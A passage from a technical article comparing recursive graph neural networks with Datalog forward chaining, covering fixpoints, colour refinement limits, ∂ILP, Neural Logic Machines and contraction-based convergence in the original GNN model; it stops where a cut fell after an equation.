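# Recursive message-passing networks for relational reasoning and their relation to graph neural networks

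## Facts, rules and messages

Relational reasoning means drawing conclusions about objects from how they relate to one another. If the Paris Metro runs from Odeon to Saint-Michel and from Saint-Michel to Châtelet, a passenger can travel from Odeon to Châtelet, even though no single link joins the two. Logic-based systems derive such conclusions by applying if-then rules to known facts. Neural networks work on numbers instead, and training adjusts their parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples.

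A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for inputs made of objects and relations. Each object is a node, each relation between two objects is an edge, and each node holds a state, usually a list of numbers. In message passing, the network recomputes the state of every node from its own state and the states of its neighbours. A network that repeats the same recomputation until nothing changes behaves much like forward chaining in logic. Forward chaining applies rules to known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it finds no new ones. The two procedures match step for step in small cases but differ in others.

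### Facts and rules

A fact states that a property holds of an object or that a relation holds between objects. Take five objects, a to e, and the facts Edge(a,b), Edge(b,c), Edge(c,d) and Edge(d,e), which form a directed path. Add one more fact, Reached(a). A rule is an if-then statement with variables, for example:

*Reached(x) and Edge(x,y) give Reached(y).*

The part before "give" is the body of the rule, and the part after is the head. The variables stand for any objects, so this one rule covers every edge of every graph.

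Datalog is the language of such rules. It has no function symbols, so no rule can build a new object out of old ones, and its basic form has no negation. It does have recursion. Reached occurs in both the head and the body above, so the rule can work on its own output. In *Datalog*, a chapter of their database textbook (1995), Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu motivate recursion with the example of the Metro during a strike, when some links are missing. Relational calculus, the standard query language without recursion, can express "all stations fewer than n stops from Odeon" for any chosen n, but not "all stations reachable from Odeon".

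The immediate consequence operator T maps a set of facts I to the set of facts that the rules derive from I in one application. A fact belongs to T(I) when replacing the variables of some rule with objects gives a rule with that fact as its head and only facts from I in its body. Definitions differ on whether T also returns the facts in I. Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, leaves them out and then defines a second operator, T′(I) = I ∪ T(I), which keeps them.

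On the path, plain T turns the five starting facts into Reached(b) alone and loses the edges. The textbook's operator keeps relations that no rule derives, such as Edge, but would still drop Reached(a). Applying it repeatedly would leave only one Reached fact at a time, for each node along the path in turn, and then none. With T′, the Reached facts accumulate and the four Edge facts stay in place throughout the run below. Forward chaining is the repeated application of T′.

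| Round | New fact | Reached facts after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | | Reached(a) |
| 1 | Reached(b) | Reached(a), Reached(b) |
| 2 | Reached(c) | Reached(a), Reached(b), Reached(c) |
| 3 | Reached(d) | Reached(a), Reached(b), Reached(c), Reached(d) |
| 4 | Reached(e) | Reached(a), Reached(b), Reached(c), Reached(d), Reached(e) |
| 5 | none | the same five facts |

In round 5, the rule applies along all four edges and derives Reached(b) to Reached(e) again, but all four facts are already known. Over the whole run, the rule makes 14 derivations to gain four facts. This method is called naive evaluation, and *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) gives the wasted work as the reason database systems seldom use it. Message-passing networks do work this way, and recompute every node in each round, including those that have already settled.

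The process must stop because T′ never discards a fact and, without function symbols, there are only finitely many facts to derive. The bound in *Datalog* counts the given facts of underived relations plus every possible fact of the derived ones. Here that is four Edge facts and five Reached facts, nine in all. Five of them are present at the start, so at most four rounds can add anything, and the path uses all four. Once a round adds nothing, the set is a fixpoint, meaning that applying T′ again leaves it unchanged. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) bases its definition of what a program derives on the same finiteness argument. If a program has a function symbol s, the fact Number(0) and the rule "Number(x) gives Number(s(x))", the run never ends.

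An operator T is monotone if I ⊆ J implies T(I) ⊆ T(J), so adding facts never removes a conclusion. Datalog rules without negation have this property, since extra facts cannot remove a fact that a rule body needs. Forward chaining therefore ends in the *least* fixpoint. To see this, let J be any fixpoint that contains the starting facts. J contains the set at round 0. If J contains the set at round k, then by monotonicity T′(J), which equals J, contains the set at round k+1. By induction, J contains everything that forward chaining derives.

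Larger fixpoints can exist. If the graph also has two objects f and g, with Edge(f,g) and Edge(g,f) but no connection to the path, then adding both Reached(f) and Reached(g) to the least fixpoint gives another fixpoint, because each of the two facts can be derived from the other. Forward chaining derives neither, because neither follows from the starting facts, and Datalog treats facts it does not derive as false. Every fact in the least fixpoint has a proof from the starting facts and first appears in the round equal to the height of its shallowest proof. Reached(e) needs four successive rule applications, so it first appears in round 4.

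### The same example as a network

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought at least eight earlier models under one scheme. Their inputs were molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In slightly more general notation, one round of the scheme is

$$m_v^{t+1} = \bigoplus_{u \to v} M(h_v^t,\, h_u^t,\, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U(h_v^t,\, m_v^{t+1}),$$

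where $h_v^t$ is the state of node v after t rounds and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge from u to v. The message function M computes one message for each incoming edge. The aggregation ⊕ combines these messages into a single value that does not depend on their order; Gilmer and colleagues take the sum, while Veličković (2022), in *Message Passing All the Way Up*, admits any function with this property, such as the maximum. The update U computes the new state from the old state and the aggregate. After the last round a readout R turns states into an answer. For molecules, R pools all the atoms into one prediction. For a question about single nodes it reads each node separately.

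The path needs only one true-or-false feature per node: 1 if the node is reached, 0 if not. Let the message be the sender's state, the aggregation the maximum (0 for a node without incoming edges), and the update the maximum of the old state and the aggregate:

$$h_v^{t+1} = \max\Big(h_v^t,\ \max_{u \to v} h_u^t\Big).$$

The states, with digits in the order a, b, c, d, e, are 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110, 11111, and 11111 again. These are the six rows of the table above in another notation, and the parts correspond as follows.

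| Forward chaining | Message passing | On the path |
|---|---|---|
| object | node | b |
| fact about one object | feature with value 1 | Reached(b) becomes $h_b = 1$ |
| given relation between two objects | edge | Edge(a,b) becomes a → b |
| rule body | message and aggregation | some node with value 1 has an edge to b |
| rule head | update | b takes the value 1 |
| one application of all rules | one round | a step from row to row |
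| fixpoint | states that another round leaves unchanged | 11111 |

The maximum corresponds to "there is some". The variable x occurs in the body but not in the head, so one suitable x is enough and more make no difference. The old state in the update serves the same purpose as the union in T′; without it, the single 1 would again move down the path and disappear. The variables correspond to shared parameters. All nodes use the same message and update functions, as Grohe (2021) stresses in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, just as one rule applies to all objects.

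Papers use different conventions for the direction of message passing, which can confuse a reader who moves between them. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) encodes facts much as in the table, but each node aggregates over the targets of its outgoing edges. Under that convention, the network above would find the nodes *from which* a marked node is reachable. On this path, the only such node is *a*. Reversing the edges, or storing both directions under separate labels, fixes the mismatch.

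Node features hold facts about single objects, so the network cannot derive a new relation such as Path(a,c). The textbook's program for finding all such pairs, when run on a five-node path, adds 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 facts in successive rounds. To reproduce that run, a network needs somewhere to store facts about pairs, such as an extra node for each pair.

### Fixed depth and recurrence

In a fixed-depth GNN, the designer sets the number of rounds, or layers, in advance. With two layers, the path network stops at 11100. The mark has reached only as far as node c, so the readout wrongly labels d and e as unreached. Four layers are enough for this graph but not for a path of six nodes. A recurrent GNN repeats the same layer a variable number of times, so it can run as many rounds as the path requires.

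*Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic* (Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev, 2024) shows that no GNN with a fixed number of layers can compute reachability on all graphs, but that a recurrent GNN can, using essentially the update above. The same applies to the Metro problem, where any fixed distance is easy to handle but arbitrary distances require recursion.

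To be recurrent in this sense, a network must allow the number of rounds to grow with the input. Reusing the same parameters in each round is not enough. Gilmer and colleagues did so in all their experiments but fixed the number of steps beforehand, whereas, as they note, an older network by Scarselli and others ran until convergence. If the number of rounds can grow, something has to end the run. In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026), a halting function does this, using the states of all nodes together. A single node is a poor guide, as the path shows, where e keeps the value 0 for three rounds and changes in the fourth. Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues write in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025) that earlier proposals either assumed the size of the graph was known or did not guarantee stopping. Halting rules have since become a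 research topic of their own.

The terms "recurrent", "recursive", "iterated" and "looped" GNN all refer to a network that applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output. In language processing, however, "recursive neural networks" combine word vectors along a parse tree, from the leaves up to the root, and compute each node only once.

### Nodes that message passing cannot separate

Message passing has limits that more rounds do not remove. The standard tool for finding them is colour refinement, which repeatedly labels nodes by their neighbours' labels. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its initial features. In each round, its new colour is the pair of its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' old colours, with repeats counted. Two nodes of the same colour therefore continue to share a colour only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. On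 a graph with n nodes, the groups of same-coloured nodes stop splitting in fewer than n rounds.

If all edges run both ways, every node in a ring of six nodes has two neighbours, and so does every node in two separate triangles. If all these nodes start with the same colour, they still share a colour after one round, and by the same reasoning after every later round. In a message-passing network where all nodes start alike, a node on the ring and a node in a triangle each receive two identical messages and combine them with the same functions, so they end in the same state whatever the parameters and the number of rounds.

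As Grohe states the result, some GNN separates two nodes if and only if colour refinement gives them different colours. Morris and others and Xu and others proved this independently. The equivalence also holds round by round. *Learning Graph Neural Networks using Exact Compression* (2023) states that a GNN with d layers cannot distinguish nodes that have the same colour after d rounds of refinement.

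That limit means that no choice of parameters can make the two-layer path network work. After two rounds of refinement, with colours travelling along the edges, node d has the same colour on the path as on a copy in which a is unmarked. A two-layer network must therefore give the same answer for d in both cases, although the right answers differ.

Datalog is more expressive than plain message passing here. The rule "Edge(x,y), Edge(y,z) and Edge(z,x) give InTriangle(x)" distinguishes the ring from the triangles in a single application. Because x appears in both the first and third edges, the rule checks that the third edge ends at the object where the first began. Messages carry objects' states but not their identities, so when all states are equal, a message that has returned to its starting object is indistinguishable from any other. Only some Datalog rules therefore have a counterpart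 in plain message passing.

This limitation is narrower than the example may suggest. *Sharp Bounds for Common Spanning Forests under Color Refinement* (2026) recalls that the bound applies to standard networks whose nodes start with identical features, and that refinement separates any two trees of different shape and any two different connected graphs with exactly one cycle each. Marking nodes also helps. If one node of the ring and one node of one triangle are marked Reached, the rule spreads the mark to six nodes in the ring but only three in the triangles. A network that aggregates by maximum can distinguish less than colour refinement does because it cannot tell one marked neighbour from three, but the Reached rule does not need that distinction.

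### Where the analogy is loose

The path network imitates forward chaining so well because its designer chose every part for that purpose. The general equation alone does not guarantee nearly as close a match.

States are vectors of real numbers, and a threshold is needed to turn a value such as 0.4 into a fact. The values need not settle in finitely many rounds. Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, describes a small network in which a node without neighbours follows the update z ← ½ − z/2. Starting from 0, its state goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, alternating above and below ⅓ and getting closer each time without reaching it. A procedure that stops only when nothing changes would therefore run forever unless it allowed some tolerance. Answers can settle even when states do not. If sums replace both maxima in the path network, the state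 of node b goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, but the readout "greater than zero" is correct for all five nodes from round 4 on. Perhaps for this reason, Pflueger and colleagues require only that a node's classification become stable, not its state.

Monotonicity is not guaranteed either. A negative parameter lets an active neighbour switch a node off, which no Datalog rule without negation can do. Sergot gives an example with the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", where the operator T turns the empty set into {p, q} and {p, q} back into the empty set, so it alternates between them forever. Two connected nodes do the same if both start at 0 and each takes the value 1 exactly when the other has 0. Pflueger and colleagues fix the output at 0 for nodes whose classification never settles. Some networks avoid the problem by design, for instance by making the update a contraction, which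 brings any two states closer together each time. Bonet gives another condition that can be checked from the parameters: the update is monotone if the network uses maximum aggregation and has no negative weights.

A network that converges may still reach the wrong equilibrium. The equilibrium equations generally have several solutions, as with f and g, and which one the network reaches depends on the path its states take from their starting values, whereas forward chaining always reaches the least solution.

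The analogy is probably weakest for the rules themselves. In forward chaining a person writes the rules, whereas in the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues the message, update and readout functions are all learned from examples. The equation can express the Reached rule, but it can also express many other functions that give the same answers on the training graphs, and some of these give wrong answers on longer paths or at nodes with more neighbours.

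## Networks built to carry out forward chaining

Building the network from rules, or restricting training to choices that behave like rules, can exclude such wrong functions. In a design from 1994, a person supplies the rules and each rule becomes a unit of the network. Two designs from the late 2010s learn from examples instead. One selects explicit rules from a list of candidates, and the other replaces the rules with small trained networks.

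### One hidden unit per rule

Hölldobler and Kalinke published their translation from logic programs to networks in a 1994 workshop paper. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, gives a revised and extended version. The translation applies to propositional programs, whose facts contain no variables and can be written as single letters. Each unit in the network outputs 1 if the sum of its weighted inputs reaches its threshold, and 0 otherwise.

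The network has an input unit and an output unit for every fact, all with threshold 0.5, and a hidden unit for every rule. Each hidden unit receives a connection from the input unit of every fact in the rule's body, with weight 1, or −1 if the fact is negated. It sends a connection of weight 1 to the output unit of the rule's head. Its threshold is the number of non-negated facts in the body minus 0.5, so it becomes active only when the whole body holds.

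An example program has three rules: "p", "p gives q", and "p and q give r". The first rule has an empty body, so it states a fact.

| Rule | Inputs to its hidden unit | Threshold | Sends weight 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | none | −0.5 | p |
| p gives q | p (weight 1) | 0.5 | q |
| p and q give r | p and q (weight 1 each) | 1.5 | r |

The first hidden unit is always active because its empty sum, 0, exceeds its threshold of −0.5. The third receives 1 when only p holds, which is too little to activate it, and 2 when p and q both hold, which is enough.

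One pass from input to output computes the immediate consequence operator T. Connections of weight 1 carry the value of each output unit back to the input unit for the same fact, and the network then repeats the pass. If the digits give the truth values of p, q and r in that order, the network goes from 000 to 100, 110 and 111, and then stays at 111, which is the least fixpoint of T.

The network computes T, not T′, so the fact p stays true only because its own rule rederives it every round. Without that rule, a network that starts at 100 moves to 010 and then to 000.

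This program reaches 111 from all eight possible starting states. Hitzler and colleagues show that any program whose operator T is a contraction under some measure of distance between sets of facts likewise reaches a single final state from every starting state. Programs without circular dependencies meet this condition. The two rules "q gives r" and "r gives q" depend on each other and fail to meet it. Their network stays at 00 or 11 if it starts there, but if it starts at 10 it alternates between 10 and 01 forever, although neither rule contains a negation. A program without negation is sure to reach its least fixpoint only if every unit in the network starts at 0.

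The hidden layer is necessary because direct connections from input to output cannot implement both "s and t give r" and "u and v give r". The weights of s and t would have to add up to at least the threshold of r, and so would those of u and v, so all four would add up to at least twice the threshold. But s and u together must not activate r, and neither must t and v, so the same four weights would also have to add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

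How quickly the network settles depends on the program. For n rules without negation, Hitzler and colleagues give a worst case of 3n steps, counting each layer's update as a step. Parallel hardware does not speed up a chain in which each fact yields the next. If half the facts are given and each of those yields one other, the network settles in five steps, however large the program is.

The serious restriction is the lack of variables. The Reached rule for the five-node path would need a separate copy and hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of nodes. A sixth node would raise this to 36 copies. With function symbols, the number of copies can be infinite.

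In 1999 Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr handled the infinite case by encoding a set of facts as a single real number. They numbered the facts and added $4^{-i}$ for each fact i in the set, so the set of facts 1 and 2 became 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.3125. The operator T then becomes a function from numbers to numbers. For programs without circular dependencies whose facts can be numbered suitably, this function is continuous, so by a general theorem a network with one hidden layer can approximate it as closely as desired. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) point out in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* that the result is hard to use because it requires numbers of unlimited precision. Fact 30, for example, adds less than $10^{-18}$ to the sum, which is too small to change a value of 0.25 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

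The 1994 network also cannot learn by gradient descent, the usual training method. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, but a small change rarely alters the output of a unit that jumps from 0 to 1. Later researchers replaced the hidden units with smooth ones and trained those. After training, the rules could no longer be read from the weights, and recovering them required separate extraction methods.

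### Choosing among candidate rules

Inductive logic programming is the task of finding rules that, together with given background facts, derive all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Evans and Grefenstette's system, differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), finds such rules by gradient descent through a smooth version of forward chaining.

The user supplies a template that lists the relations the system may invent, limits the number of variables in each rule, and sets whether a rule's body may use derived relations, which recursion requires. The system generates every rule that fits the template. Each rule has exactly two facts in its body, contains no names of particular objects, and uses only relations between at most two objects. Two rules define each derived relation, and every possible pair of candidate rules has a trainable weight. A softmax turns these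 weights into positive numbers that sum to 1.

Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1, and the vector $a_t$ holds all the values after t rounds. A candidate rule c gives fact k the value

$$F_c(a_t)[k] = \max_{(i,j)} \; a_t[i]\cdot a_t[j],$$

where (i,j) runs over the pairs of facts from which c derives k. The product plays the part of "and", and the maximum plays the part of "there is some". For a pair of rules (c,d) that could define relation p, the system takes the larger of the two results. It then averages over all pairs with their softmax weights w and merges the average with the old values:

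$$b_t = \sum_{p}\sum_{(c,d)} w^{p}_{cd}\,\max\big(F_c(a_t),F_d(a_t)\big), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + b_t - a_t\cdot b_t .$$

All operations on vectors apply entry by entry. The merging step corresponds to the union in T′, and no value ever falls.

Suppose the pair "Start(x) gives Reached(x)" and "Reached(x) and Edge(x,y) give Reached(y)" has weight 0.9, and the remaining pairs contribute nothing. If Start(a) and Edge(a,b) have value 1, Reached(a) is 0.9 after one round and 0.99 after two. Reached(b) is 0.81 after two rounds and about 0.98 after three. Small errors grow in the same way, so if a wrong pair with weight 0.1 derives a false fact in every round, that fact's value exceeds 0.5 in round seven. The result therefore depends on the number of rounds, which the template fixes in advance. The problem disappears once training has moved nearly all the weight to a single pair. Evans and Grefenstette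 found that this happened on error-free data whenever training did not get stuck.

The 20 small test tasks for ∂ILP covered arithmetic, lists, family relations and graphs. From the numbers 0 to 10, ∂ILP invented the relation "two above" and learned that 0 is even and that any number two above an even number is even. To recognise nodes on a cycle, it invented a recursive relation for "there is a path from x to y" and tested whether a node has a path to itself. These learned rules apply to inputs of any size, and an ordinary Datalog engine can run them to a fixpoint without the limit on rounds used in training.

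∂ILP solved each of the 20 tasks in at least one run. Metagol, a leading symbolic system, solved 17 given the same 24 hours. On the other three, its recursion looped forever when the data contained a cycle, which cannot happen in forward chaining without function symbols.

∂ILP's success depended on its random starting weights. In 200 runs per task, each with different starting weights, it succeeded every time on 11 tasks, including connectedness and cycles, but in only 48.5% of runs on even numbers with the invented relation and 10% on multiples of three. Evans and Grefenstette do not consider this a serious problem, because one can repeat training and keep the run with the lowest training error. That argument relies on ∂ILP being restricted to general rules, which leaves it little room to memorise examples.

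The choice of operations had a large effect on training, even among operations that give the same results on values of exactly 0 and 1. On the mutually recursive definition of even and odd numbers, success fell from 100% to 34% when the merging step took the maximum of old and new values, the closest equivalent of a union, and to 44% when the minimum replaced the product. Unlike the operations they replaced, the maximum and the minimum pass a training signal to only one of their two inputs.

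∂ILP can tolerate some wrong labels because it minimises an average error, whereas a symbolic system that must fit every example fails if a single label is wrong. Evans and Grefenstette swapped a share of the positive and negative labels on six tasks. With 5% wrong labels, the mean squared test error remained zero on all six. With 10%, it was zero on four, 0.005 on connectedness and 0.065 on the relation "son of". With 20%, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. They also connected ∂ILP to an image classifier they had pretrained on handwritten digits. The combined system learned "less than" from pairs of images even when training left out 70% of the number pairs.

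The price is memory. With n possible facts, t rounds, |C| objects and N candidate pairs of rules, the main vectors take up

$$2\,n\,t\,N + 3\,n\,|C|\,N$$

numbers, and n grows with the square of |C| when relations join two objects. Five relations, ten objects, ten rounds and 100 candidates for each of the two rules defining a single relation already require about 250 million numbers. With twenty objects the figure is 1.6 billion. Relations between three objects would make n grow with the cube, which is why ∂ILP excludes them. Evans and Grefenstette first tried a cheaper version with one weight per rule instead of one per pair, but it got stuck on the harder tasks.

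### A small trained network in place of rules

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) drops the list of candidates. Its network stores facts in a separate table for each arity, the number of objects a relation joins. With m objects, each property fills m entries, each relation between two objects fills m(m−1), and each relation between three fills m(m−1)(m−2). Every entry is a number between 0 and 1.

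A layer computes its new table for arity r from three tables of the previous layer. It copies the table for arity r−1 along an additional object, an operation called expansion, and uses the table for arity r unchanged. It removes one object from the table for arity r+1 by taking both the maximum and the minimum over that object, which correspond to "there is some" and "for all". Dong and colleagues call this operation reduction. The layer then lines up the entries for all orderings of the same objects and passes them through a small network, which computes the new entries. The layer uses the same network for all combinations of objects, so the number of parameters does not depend on m.

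The rule "Edge(x,y) and Edge(y,z) give TwoSteps(x,z)" is an example. Expansion copies Edge into the table for triples, reordering puts Edge(x,y) and Edge(y,z) in the same entry, and the small network can compute "and". In the next layer, reduction takes the maximum over y. The table for triples can also represent the triangle rule that plain message passing cannot express, because an entry for (x,y,z) can use all three edges at once.

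Each layer of this fixed-depth network has its own parameters, and the number of layers limits the number of inference steps. The proof that the network can carry out forward chaining therefore covers only rules without recursion, which Dong and colleagues arrange in order and assign to successive layers. They leave recursive rules to future work.

They chose depth and maximum arity separately for each task. Joining two paths takes two layers, as in the TwoSteps example, so four layers can cover paths of up to four edges, and they used four for that task. They used eight for paths of up to six edges. The table gives the tasks with the largest test inputs. Its last column shows how many of ten training runs reached the required training error or, in the three tasks with an agent, passed a final exam without a mistake.

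| Task | Objects in training | Objects in test | Result | Depth | Maximum arity | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five family relations | 20 | 100 | 100% | 4 | 3 | 2 to 10 |
| Path of at most six edges | 10 | 50 | 100% | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 10 | 50 | 100% | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Sorting | 4–10 | 50 | 100%, 45 swaps | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Path finding | 3–12 | 50 | 100%, 4 moves | 5 | 3 | 6 |
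| Blocks world | 2–12 | 50 | 100%, 84 moves | 7 | 2 | 4 |

A memory network, which answers by repeatedly looking up stored facts, never solved the blocks world, where an agent restacks blocks to match a target arrangement. With 50 objects it found 12% of paths, and it sorted 90% of lists but needed 987 swaps on average. ∂ILP also scored 100% on the family tasks and on every graph task except "exactly two outgoing edges", which would have required a relation between three objects. It could not handle sorting, path finding or the blocks world.

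The scores show that the learned functions work with more objects, but not that they support longer chains of inference. In path finding, the target was always four steps away, whatever the size of the graph, and training had included distances of up to five. The definition of "uncle" is the same in a family of 100 as in a family of 20, so identifying one takes no more steps of inference. In sorting and the blocks world, the agent runs the network again before each move, so a long solution consists of many short inferences. Dong and colleagues also describe sorting as easy, since the input includes the comparison of every pair of numbers and an agent can finish by repeatedly swapping any pair that is in the wrong order.

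Despite the perfect scores, training did not always succeed. Only two runs in ten learned "maternal great-uncle", which is rare in random family trees, and training on families of up to 30 people raised this to five. For the agent tasks, Dong and colleagues presented instances in order of size and required the network to pass a test before advancing. Solutions from successful runs were dependable, and one blocks-world network had no failures on 100,000 further instances.

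Raising the maximum arity increases computation the most. With 50 objects, a relation among three objects has 117,600 entries, and a relation among four has more than 5.5 million. Dong and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than about 1,000 objects.

### Differences between the designs, and later work

| | Hölldobler–Kalinke network | ∂ILP | Neural Logic Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | a person writes them | training selects them from candidates | training produces weights, not explicit rules |
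| Number of rounds | until nothing changes | set in the template | one per layer, set for each task |
| Same update in every round | yes | yes | no |
| Readable as rules | yes, one hidden unit each | yes, from the largest weights | no |
| Objects per relation | none (no variables) | at most two | two to four in the tests |

Of these networks, only the one that does not learn runs to a fixpoint. ∂ILP comes closest to combining learning with recursion, and its memory requirements have influenced much of the later work on rule learning.

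*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) avoids that problem by giving up recursion. It learns rules whose bodies can branch and contain cycles, where earlier memory-saving systems allowed only chains. It iterates message passing to a fixpoint, but its nodes are the variables of a single rule, and its messages narrow down which objects each variable can stand for. A rule may mention its own head in its body, but the system checks the body only against the given facts, never against its own conclusions, so the Reached rule would advance by one edge and stop. Extracting readable rules afterwards usually loses some accuracy. The system is still slow on open questions such as "which objects stand in this relation to a?", because it tests every object in turn. On one standard collection of facts this took about 40 hours on four A100 processors.

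*ANDRE* (2026) does not use a template. The method gradually learns whether to include, negate or leave out each relation that could appear in a rule's body, and additional penalties push the result towards a valid rule. The paper reports that the method scales to large collections of facts and tolerates wrong labels.

Mejri (2026), in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, returns to propositional programs with one unit per rule and to the 1994 threshold, the number of facts in the body minus one half, but the units are smooth and the update can only raise values. Mejri gives a formula for the weights and proves that the network derives exactly the right facts, but only if it is stopped within a limited range of rounds. A smooth unit never outputs exactly 0, so every underivable fact gains a little in each round, and if the network runs forever, in general all facts end up true. The correct answer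 is therefore not a fixpoint of this network.

If at most ten rules share a head, the answer remains correct for at least 360,000 rounds, far more than the 32 or fewer needed by the test programs, which had up to 504 facts and 648 rules. The network answered all 2,000 test cases correctly. However, these tests used weights from the formula, and Mejri notes that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them. A unit that outputs exactly 0 below its threshold would stop the leak, but Mejri decided against it because its slope is zero at the threshold, which would hinder training.

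## The original graph neural network and convergence by contraction

A network can both learn from examples and run to a fixpoint. The first graph neural network, which Scarselli, Gori and colleagues described in *The Graph Neural Network Model* (2009), did so without rules or candidate lists. Each node n has a label $l_n$, a fixed description that comes with the input, and a state $x_n$ that the network computes. In the form used in the experiments, the state is a sum over the node's neighbours:

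$$x_n = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{ne}(n)} h_w(l_n,\, l_{(n,u)},\, x_u,\, l_u).$$

All nodes share the trained function $h_w$, and a second trained function computes each node's output from its state and label. Earlier recursive neural networks worked only on graphs without cycles. States on a cycle depend on each other and cannot be computed one by one, so Scarselli and colleagues treated the equation as a system to solve. Starting from arbitrary states, the network updates all nodes at once and repeats the update until the states change by less than a chosen threshold. The number of rounds therefore depends on the input, which makes this first GNN a recurrent one.

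### One fixpoint from every start

Write F for the update of all states together. F is a contraction if some factor λ below 1 satisfies

$$\lVert F(x) - F(y) \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert x - y \rVert$$

for any two sets of states x and y. Two different fixpoints cannot then exist. The update would leave both where they are, and so keep their distance, but it must also shrink that distance. Repeated updates approach the single fixpoint from any start, because each round changes the states by at most λ times as much as the round before. This is Banach's fixed point theorem. With λ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the initial distance to less than a thousandth.

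The theorem also justifies the stopping threshold. If the last round changed the states by ε, the remaining distance to the fixpoint is at most ελ/(1 − λ), which is ε for λ = 0.5 but 99ε for λ = 0.99. In Scarselli and colleagues' experiments, 5 to 15 rounds were generally enough. SAILab, a laboratory at the University of Siena, where Scarselli and Gori worked, notes that in practice one can simply cap the number of rounds.

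F must remain a contraction while training changes the parameters, and Scarselli and colleagues used two methods to achieve this. In the linear version, the model multiplies each neighbour's state $x_u$ by a matrix before adding it to the sum. A small network computes the matrix entries from the labels, and a bounded function keeps them between −1 and 1. The model then multiplies the entries by λ/(s·|ne(u)|), where s is the length of the state vector and |ne(u)| is the number of u's neighbours. The total influence of u on its neighbours therefore cannot exceed λ, whatever the parameters.

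The nonlinear version uses an ordinary neural network for $h_w$ and adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty is zero while the norm of the derivative of F is below the desired factor, and it grows with the square of any excess. This discourages violations but does not rule them out. In most passes through the training data, no node exceeded the limit, and in the rest, usually one to five nodes did.

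### Gradients at the fixpoint

The usual way to train a recurrent network, backpropagation through time, stores the states of every round and works backwards through them. Scarselli and colleagues needed only the final states. Let J be the derivative of F with respect to the states, taken at the fixpoint, and let c be the derivative of the error with respect to the states through the readout alone. The method, which goes back to Almeida and Pineda in 1987, iterates

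$$z \leftarrow zJ + c$$

until z settles. Each entry of z then tells how much the error would respond to a small push on one state, including the effects that travel around the graph and come back. Multiplying z by the derivative of F with respect to the parameters, and adding the readout's own contribution, gives the exact gradient. Memory use does not grow with the number of rounds.

This works because the contraction guarantees that the iteration for z also converges. It also guarantees that the fixpoint changes smoothly with the parameters. In a system with several fixpoints, a tiny parameter change can make the network jump from one to another, and the gradient is undefined at such a jump.

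### The price: influence fades with distance

Suppose the network is at its fixpoint and the label of node p changes. Assume for simplicity that each node reads only its own label and its neighbours' states, and measure distance by the largest difference at any node. Now continue the iteration from the old fixpoint. In round 1 only p changes, say by δ. In round 2 no state can change by more than λδ, in round 3 by more than λ²δ, and so on. A node d hops away from p first changes in round d + 1, so over the whole run it changes by at most

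$$\lambda^{d}\delta + \lambda^{d+1}\delta + \lambda^{d+2}\delta + \dots = \frac{\lambda^{d}}{1-\lambda}\,\delta .$$

For λ = 0.5 and d = 10, the bound is about 0.002δ. On a directed path with the linear update $h_v = \lambda h_u + b_v$, where u is the node before v, the change passes through each node once, so only the first term remains and the effect is exactly δ/1024, or about 0.001δ.

The maximum-based update from the path example carries its mark without loss:

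| Hops from the marked node | Linear update, λ = 0.5 | Linear update, λ = 0.9 | Maximum update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.00000003 | 0.07 | 1 |

Liu, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *MGNNI*, proved a bound of the same form for a later linear model and checked it on chains, where the task is to pass information from one end to the other. They set the first node's features to zero and measured how much the other nodes' fixpoint states changed. With a factor of 0.5, the effect was numerically zero at around 25 hops. A factor closer to 1 extends the reach, but the iteration then needs more rounds, and they found that it became unstable and struggled to converge. The same fading affects training, because z also shrinks by a factor of λ with every hop, so an error at one node does little to correct the computation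 ten hops away.

This was hard to notice in the 2009 tests. In one of them, the network had to find the nodes of a small pattern hidden in a random graph of at most 18 nodes. The nonlinear version classified 87.3% of nodes correctly and the linear version 86.5%, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary network given only each node's own label. Using the edges clearly improved accuracy, but the task did not require long chains of inference.

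### A unique fixpoint and a least one

A contraction has a single fixpoint, whereas a monotone operator may have several, of which forward chaining reaches the least. The starting states of a contraction do not affect the result, so a fact given only as a starting state fades away. It has to be given as a label, which the update uses in every round, much like the fact p in the Hölldobler–Kalinke network. In the maximum network, the starting states determine the result. A false mark on f or g, the two nodes that point at each other, stays forever, whereas a contraction recovers from any disturbance of its states.

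A contraction can even settle the case of f and g without relying on the start. Let $b_v$ be 1 for marked nodes and 0 for all others, and take the update

$$h_v = \max\Big(b_v,\ \lambda \max_{u \to v} h_u\Big).$$

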